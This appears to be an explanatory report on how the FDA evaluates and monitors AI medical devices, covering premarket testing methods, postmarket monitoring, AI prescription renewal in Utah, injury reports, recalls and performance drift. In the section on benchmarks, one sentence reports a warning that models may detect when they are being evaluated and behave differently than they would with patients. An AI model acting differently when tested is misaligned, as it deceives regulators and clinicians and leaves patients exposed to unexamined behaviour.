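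The company would have to test its own product, not just the general-purpose model inside it, because two products built on the same model may behave very differently if their instructions and safeguards differ.

Benchmarks can still be misleading. If a model's training data included the test questions, a high score may reflect memorized answers. Ho warned the advisory committee that models can sometimes detect when they are being evaluated, and may then behave differently than they would with patients.

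The maker would therefore confirm the results under more realistic conditions. The FDA describes five methods, in increasing order of rigor:

1. Running the software on inputs from past patients.
2. Running it alongside real care without letting its output affect patients, which the FDA calls shadow deployment.
3. Having it interact with actors trained to play patients.
4. Asking clinicians to judge its performance on real cases.
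5. Studying patients prospectively, sometimes in a randomized trial.

The FDA does not expect every device to need the last of these. Shadow deployment could work well for a tool that assesses how urgently patients need care, because researchers can compare its hidden advice with what happened to the patients. It is much less useful for a therapy chatbot, because patients can't benefit from replies they never see. Clinicians could judge whether the chatbot's answers were appropriate, but only a prospective study with a comparison group could show that it relieved depression.

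The FDA suggests comparing the software with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice" when a question has no single correct answer. A median clinician's written reply may be a low standard for a product that patients use alone, because a clinician can also notice a patient's expression, call a relative or arrange another appointment.

### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after

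The paper's most contentious idea is that the FDA might accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors the device more closely after release. The maker could repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of conversations, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics strongly supports this trade. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model on one group of people, and that the study's cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. The firm advises companies that would save money under this approach, but its point about changing models is sound. Many mental health chatbots depend on another company's language model, which that company may update at any time. Dorsey told the advisory committee that a patient taking the antidepressant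 fluoxetine should still be getting fluoxetine after the 12-week trial ends, and that the FDA needs a comparable way to detect substantive changes in a chatbot.

Michael Abrams of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen had argued the opposite at the November meeting. He said the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later, and that makers should have to address changes in a model's behavior before authorization. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could keep up with products that change every week.

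Monitoring is also poor at finding rare but serious errors. Suppose a chatbot badly mishandles 20 of 100,000 conversations, and clinicians review a random 1% of the 100,000. The chance that they see at least one of the 20 is about 18%. Reviewing the conversations that the software flags as dangerous would be more efficient, but it would miss crises that the software did not flag. Relying on monitoring is more reasonable for a product whose errors are frequent, visible and easy to reverse than for one that treats people at risk of suicide.

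The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not describe the evidence the agency will expect from makers. Comments were due by October 19, 2026. In its comment, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to treating all software for patients as especially risky.

A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper was meant to "inform the development of future guidance". That guidance could take some time. Covington notes that the FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, with key guidance following years later. Until then, the agency may effectively set policy through decisions on individual products, as it did in 2020 when it accepted the first plans for future software changes.

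### AI that writes the prescription

All of these proposals assume that a prescription comes from a human. Utah has already begun testing an exception. In January 2026, the state announced that an AI system from Doctronic could renew some prescriptions without a doctor's approval, under a program that relaxes state rules for companies testing AI. The program covered about 190 common drugs but excluded pain medication, ADHD drugs and injections. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI worked by itself.

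These limits remove much of the risk, especially as they exclude some drugs that people misuse. But a renewal can still be wrong if the patient has become pregnant, developed kidney disease or started taking another medicine. To catch such changes, the AI has to ask about them and the patient has to know the answers.

Doctronic has reported that its AI's treatment plans matched those of physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. This does not show how safely the AI renews prescriptions, because urgent care is a different task and agreement with physicians does not measure patient outcomes. It would be more useful to know how many of the AI's renewals a doctor would have refused, and what happened to those patients.

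The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would go further than Utah. It would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if a state authorized it to do so and the FDA had cleared, approved or otherwise authorized the technology. Neither condition requires a clinician to check individual prescriptions, so finding errors would fall mainly to the company and its regulators.

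Responsibility for such errors is unsettled, as the November 2025 meeting showed. Jacobson thought developers should bear most of the responsibility when their product directly causes harm. Andrew Trister, of the health technology company Verily, said that the organizations using AI are typically liable instead, because technology companies have no equivalent of the malpractice system. Abrams feared that companies would use FDA authorization to avoid liability to injured patients. Patricia Arean, a clinical trials researcher, suggested adapting the process by which clinicians earn and keep their credentials, with transcript reviews before release and continued checks afterward.

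The bill applies to drugs, not devices. If Congress did the same for devices, an AI system could prescribe a therapy chatbot, and "Rx only" on the label would no longer mean that a human clinician had chosen the chatbot for the patient.

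## What recalls and injury reports reveal after release

After the FDA authorizes a device, it learns about errors mainly from injury reports and recalls. Both work better for a scanner that breaks down than for software that gives a wrong answer. The agency's August 2026 discussion paper suggests accepting less evidence before release in exchange for closer monitoring, which would make this weakness matter more.

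### Who must report, and what a recall means

A manufacturer must report to the FDA any death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. It normally has 30 days to report, but only five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes these rules and tests how well they work for AI.

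Importers must report too. Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient treatment centers must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions. Physicians' offices don't have to report, but individual doctors, patients and relatives may. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

In a recall, a company corrects a fault in devices already in use or removes them from the market. For software, the correction may be an update, so patients do not necessarily lose access to the product. The FDA ranks recalls by danger, and class I is the most serious, meaning there is a reasonable chance that the product will cause serious health problems or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible problems and a slight chance of serious ones, and class III covers faults that are unlikely to cause any injury, according to Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*.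 Devices themselves are classed in the opposite order, with class III the highest risk, so a moderate-risk class II device can have a class I recall.

### How a misdiagnosis goes unreported

Suppose a program that marks suspicious spots on chest scans misses a small lung tumor. The radiologist sees no mark and reports the scan as normal. The FDA will probably hear about the error only if all of the following happen:

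1. The patient or a doctor discovers that the first result was wrong. A patient who learns a year later that they have cancer may not know that the earlier scan showed it, or that software helped to read it.
2. Someone suspects the software. The doctor may assume that the tumor grew quickly. A radiologist who finds it on the old scan may blame their own judgment, especially as the label leaves the diagnosis to them.
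3. Someone decides that the miss is reportable. If the program's stated sensitivity is 90%, it misses one cancer in ten even when it works as the FDA expected, so the miss may not look like a malfunction.
4. The reporter fits the error into the form. The main event types are death, injury and malfunction, and a late diagnosis may not clearly belong to any of them.

Even moderate losses at each step leave very few reports. If the program contributed to 1,000 missed tumors, doctors might re-examine the earlier scan in 200 cases, suspect the software in 20 of those, and report 10.

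Some errors can't be seen in a single patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates an 80% chance of disease in someone who turns out to be healthy. The estimate may have been correct, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the program gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly unreliable, but an injury report normally covers one patient. Doctors who find a program unhelpful may also stop using it without telling anyone.

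A misdiagnosis is more likely to reach the database if another test soon contradicts it. In January 2019, a patient received a negative result from HeartFlow's analysis of blood flow to the heart. The patient later had serious chest pain, a CT scan showed the result was a false negative, and doctors urgently referred the patient for a heart procedure. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" an inaccurate label for the event because HeartFlow attributed the error to one of its analysts rather than the software. But the reporting rules cover user error as well as device failure.

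### What the injury reports contain

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010–2023 to a set of 823 AI-enabled devices. Of these reports, 857 described malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. Nothing in either death report indicated that the device was responsible. About a third of the reports lacked the date of the event and all lacked its location, so researchers can't use them to tell whether a device works worse in one kind of clinic than another.

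Two products accounted for 594 of the reports. One is a laboratory system that identifies microbes, and the other is DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which consumers can buy directly. Their makers may be more careful about reporting, so the count does not show that these are the most dangerous AI devices.

In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) found 489 reports on 36 of the 691 devices they examined, and none on the other 655. Some of those 655 may be very safe, some may have few users, and some may make errors that nobody reports.

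Most reports describe a risk of harm rather than an injury. According to *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, 16% of 266 reports on machine-learning devices described actual harm and 4% described near misses. Problems with how people used the devices were rare, but a larger share of them led to harm: ten of 18 cases, compared with 33 of 248 for problems with the devices themselves.

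*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation reprinted by Tuoi Tre News, found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others may have had nothing to do with AI, since the list includes whole scanners.

The most serious allegations concern TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the about three years before TruDi's maker added AI in 2021. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. At least ten people were injured, including two who had strokes and are suing. The system's owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused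 any injury.

The increase in reports justifies an investigation, but it does not prove that AI made the system more dangerous. Reports per year rose about ninefold, so if surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the number of reports per operation would be unchanged. The AI identifies anatomy and plots a path to a chosen point, but most of the reported injuries allegedly involved wrong information about the position of the instruments, so any fault could lie in another part of the system.

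Reuters also found 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to how data was displayed, but declined to explain each case fully. If a display problem keeps a doctor from seeing an abnormal rhythm, the patient may be no better off than if the device had missed it.

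The table sorts examples from injury reports and recalls by the kind of harm they caused or could have caused.

| Kind of harm | Recorded example |
|---|---|
| Missed condition | A false negative from a heart analysis |
| False alarm | Faulty laboratory probes that gave false positives |
| Wrong condition named | Microbes that a laboratory system misidentified |
| Urgency misjudged | None in these studies |
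| Wrong treatment or dose | Software that underestimated a radiation dose |
| Weak treatment displaces an effective one | None in these studies |
| Correct output misread | A normal heart rhythm that a user took to rule out a heart attack |
| No output when needed | Emergency alerts that did not reach hospital staff |
| Crisis not recognized | None in these studies |
| Injury from the device itself | Scanner noise that could damage hearing |

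The three empty rows list harms typical of symptom checkers and therapy software. Few such products are on the FDA's AI list, and makers of chatbots outside device law have no duty to report harms, so the empty rows are not evidence that these products are safe.

Reports also can't show which of two devices is safer unless researchers know how often people use each one. Suppose one program has 50 reports from a million uses and another has five from 10,000. The second has a tenth as many reports but ten times the rate. Even these rates would mislead if one company's customers were more likely to report errors. *From model failure to system harm* found no published estimate of AI-related harm that accounts for the amount of use.

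### Recalls and clinical testing

Recalls can reveal faults before anyone is hurt, because a company may find them in its own tests. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall records for 950 AI-enabled devices. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices, counting a recall once for each device it affected.

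| Cause | Recalls | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

Diagnostic and measurement errors caused most of the recalls. Some had simple causes that a company can find without studying patients' diagnoses. Lin and colleagues list recalls for images that could appear flipped, software that could open another patient's scan, and software that logged a glucose reading twice. It is much harder to detect that a model misses slightly too many tumors in young women.

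About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices with 510(k) clearance. Part of this difference may be because many AI devices had not been on sale long enough to have a late recall. An individual device had a low chance of being recalled, at 3.4% within one year and 8.2% within five. A government spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the health department could not confirm the study's numbers.

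Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with validated devices, after adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. Lee and colleagues suggest that 510(k) review may miss early failures. They propose requiring prospective studies or making clearances expire unless the maker supplies confirmatory data.

A lack of clinical testing could plausibly lead to more recalls, but hardware may explain some of the link. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. A scanner can have a faulty lock or a cracked handle, which a study of diagnostic accuracy would not prevent. If scanners are less likely to have clinical studies, untested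 devices will have more recalls even if testing does nothing to prevent them.

Among the 903 devices Ren and colleagues studied, makers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. In a model that took hardware into account, a typical radiology device with hardware and no earlier safety reports had an estimated one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily, and there were only 43 recalled devices, too few to measure the effect of clinical testing precisely.

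Large companies' high recall numbers could also have more than one explanation. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. But large companies may also sell more hardware, have more units in use and employ more people to look for faults.

### How performance changes after release

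A device's accuracy can change when the mix of patients changes, even if its software stays the same. Researchers call this change in the mix covariate shift. Suppose a program finds 95% of cancers in older patients and 75% in younger ones. If older patients have 80% of the cancers in the maker's study, the program finds 91% of the cancers overall. At a clinic where older and younger patients each have half of the cancers, it finds 85%.

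In concept drift, the relationship between the data and the disease changes. When COVID-19 patients first arrived in American hospitals, a sepsis prediction program's alerts more than doubled within weeks, because the virus made bacterial sepsis harder to distinguish. Neither kind of change is reportable in itself. Babic and colleagues want makers to send the FDA quarterly updates if they retrain a model on significantly different data or the conditions of its use change substantially.

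Software updates also change devices after release. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of AI radiology devices had received a new software version. An update can correct or introduce an error for every user within hours. Injury reports are much harder to interpret if they do not identify the software version.

The FDA has lost some of the staff who could look for such problems. Former employees told Reuters that the agency's AI scientists used to test whether devices performed worse over time. About 15 of the 40 people in their unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The health department says it is still recruiting AI specialists.

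Congress has ordered the FDA to assess whether it needs new legal powers to monitor AI devices in use, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how best to measure these devices' performance in practice.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

A maker that finds its model's accuracy declining can retrain it without a new FDA submission if the change falls within its predetermined change control plan. FDA guidance recommends that the plan describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

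For example, a company might plan to retrain a program on scans from new hospitals. Its plan could require testing on a separate set of scans, a minimum sensitivity for each age group, and a return to the old version if the new one fails. If the update passed, the company could release it, but might have to notify users or change the labeling.

The plan for Canvas Dx, the autism aid, covers a retrained model as well as new thresholds and questions. Retraining requires reliable diagnoses for the children in the new data. If the clinicians making those diagnoses had already seen the device's result, some of its errors could influence their diagnoses and enter the next version's training data. Independent assessments would reduce this risk, but they cost more than data from ordinary practice.

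A change control plan makes a known problem easier to correct, but it does not ensure that the company finds the problem. It also helps little with an unexpected change, such as a new disease, if the necessary correction falls outside the plan.

### Prescription and over-the-counter reporting

Manufacturers have the same reporting duties for prescription and over-the-counter devices, but different people are likely to notice errors and tell them. A hospital has trained staff, medical records and its own duty to report serious injuries. A consumer using an app at home has none of these, and may never connect a late diagnosis with an earlier reassuring result.

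Prescription status does not guarantee better error reporting. A family doctor who uses a skin-cancer aid in a private office may report an error but does not have to. If a patient uses a prescribed app at home, the doctor may know no more about its errors than the manufacturer does. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices does not record prescription status, so it is difficult to compare reporting rates for prescription and nonprescription devices.

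DarioHealth's 275 reports show that consumer products can generate many complaints, although some users did not respond when the company tried to investigate, and others had made mistakes such as using expired test strips. Glucose readings are relatively easy to question, because a user can repeat the test or notice that a number does not fit their symptoms. Someone whose mole checker wrongly classifies a mole as harmless has much less reason to complain.

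Consumers may also misunderstand what a device can detect. The FDA received five reports about people whose consumer ECG device showed a normal heart rhythm while they were having a heart attack. The device could detect certain irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, as its labeling stated. At least one person delayed seeking emergency care. The manufacturer attributed the events to user error, but the fact that several people made the same mistake is also evidence that the directions were not clear enough for use without a clinician.
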